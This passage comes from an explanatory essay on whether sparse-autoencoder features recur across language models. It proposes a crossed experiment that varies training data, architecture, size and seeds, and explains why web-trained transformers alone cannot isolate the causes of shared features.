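Even a unique dictionary might not be the one the model uses, because the theorem concerns how to describe vectors, not what later layers do with them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature fires on horses and on cows seen in the dark. It might represent horses and sometimes fire in error, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Its correlations are the same either way. The paper recommends studying what a representation does in a task, which is also why researchers remove or strengthen features.

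### A study that could separate the causes

To find out why features recur, researchers need to change one possible cause at a time. Li, Vu and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), using image classifiers, image autoencoders and small language models. In one experiment, they varied the share of training examples that two models had in common. In another, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. Sharing more data and having more similar tasks each made the models' geometry more alike, and the two together had the strongest effect.

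Bangachev and colleagues looked for causes of agreement among existing models. They used ten properties, including size, release year and amount of training data, to predict how well 435 pairs of models agreed. Pairs agreed more when both models were recent and had trained on a lot of data. But these properties tend to go together, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

A crossed design would train new models in every combination, for example:

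| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training data | Two halves of one web collection with no documents in common, and a third collection from a different source |
| Architecture | Transformer and Mamba |
| Size | 70 million and 410 million parameters |
| Model seed | Five for each combination |
| SAE seed | Three for each model |

This design gives 60 models and 180 SAEs for each layer studied. All the models would use one tokenizer, and every SAE would train on activations from the same mixture of texts. The number of activations would also be the same for every SAE, because Ghosh and colleagues found that features become more reproducible with more activations. Researchers would then pool the features, remove duplicates and record which SAEs contain a match for each remaining feature.

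For a given feature, let $y$ be 1 if an SAE contains it and 0 if not. A simple model of the results is

$$y=\mu+D+A+S+\text{interactions}+R+e,$$

where $\mu$ is the average recurrence rate, $D$, $A$ and $S$ are the effects of data, architecture and size, $R$ is the effect of the model seed, and $e$ is the variation between SAE seeds. Every combination has the same number of models, so the total variation divides exactly among the terms. (A logistic version would suit yes-or-no data better, but the idea is the same.)

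As a toy example, take one feature's recurrence rates for two data sources and two architectures.

| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Books | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average rate is 0.55. The choice of data moves the rate 0.30 above or below this average, and the choice of architecture moves it by 0.05. The squared deviations add up to 0.37, of which data contributes 4 × 0.30² = 0.36 and architecture 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Data therefore explains 97 per cent of the variation.

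A feature with a rate of 0.95 in every combination is the best candidate for universality, but the shares of variation would not show this because its rate barely varies. The study should therefore also report each feature's lowest rate in any combination.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recurrence is lower between the two halves of the web collection than within one half | Models learn the feature from particular documents |
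| Recurrence drops only when the source of the text changes | The feature reflects what that source contains |
| Recurrence drops when the architecture changes | The design favours the feature |
| Models with different data agree more as they grow | Convergence with scale, as Huh and colleagues predict |
| Recurrence stays high in every combination | None of these factors is needed |

The training objective could still be the cause of the last pattern, since every model in this design predicts the next token. Adding models that fill in missing words would test this possibility but double the cost.

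### Why web-trained transformers can't settle the cause

Most candidates for an atlas are transformers trained to predict the next token of web text. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. In the crossed design, nearly all the candidates would share one combination of data, architecture and objective. Adding more models with that combination would make the recurrence rates more precise, but it wouldn't help researchers estimate the effect of any of the three factors, because none would vary among those models.

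Suppose every model in such an atlas has a feature for trade tariffs. The models might have it because tariffs exist and matter, or because the same articles about tariffs appear in all their training data. Both explanations predict a recurrence rate of 100 per cent, so we can't use the rate to choose between them. A feature for unicorns would probably recur just as widely, but only because people write about them.

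Developers' choices are another shared cause. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on current hardware. Models could converge for those reasons even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

Comparing the features of a language model with those of a model trained only on images would give better evidence of the world's influence on features than adding another hundred web-trained transformers to the atlas. It would not isolate that influence completely, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and often choose the same things.
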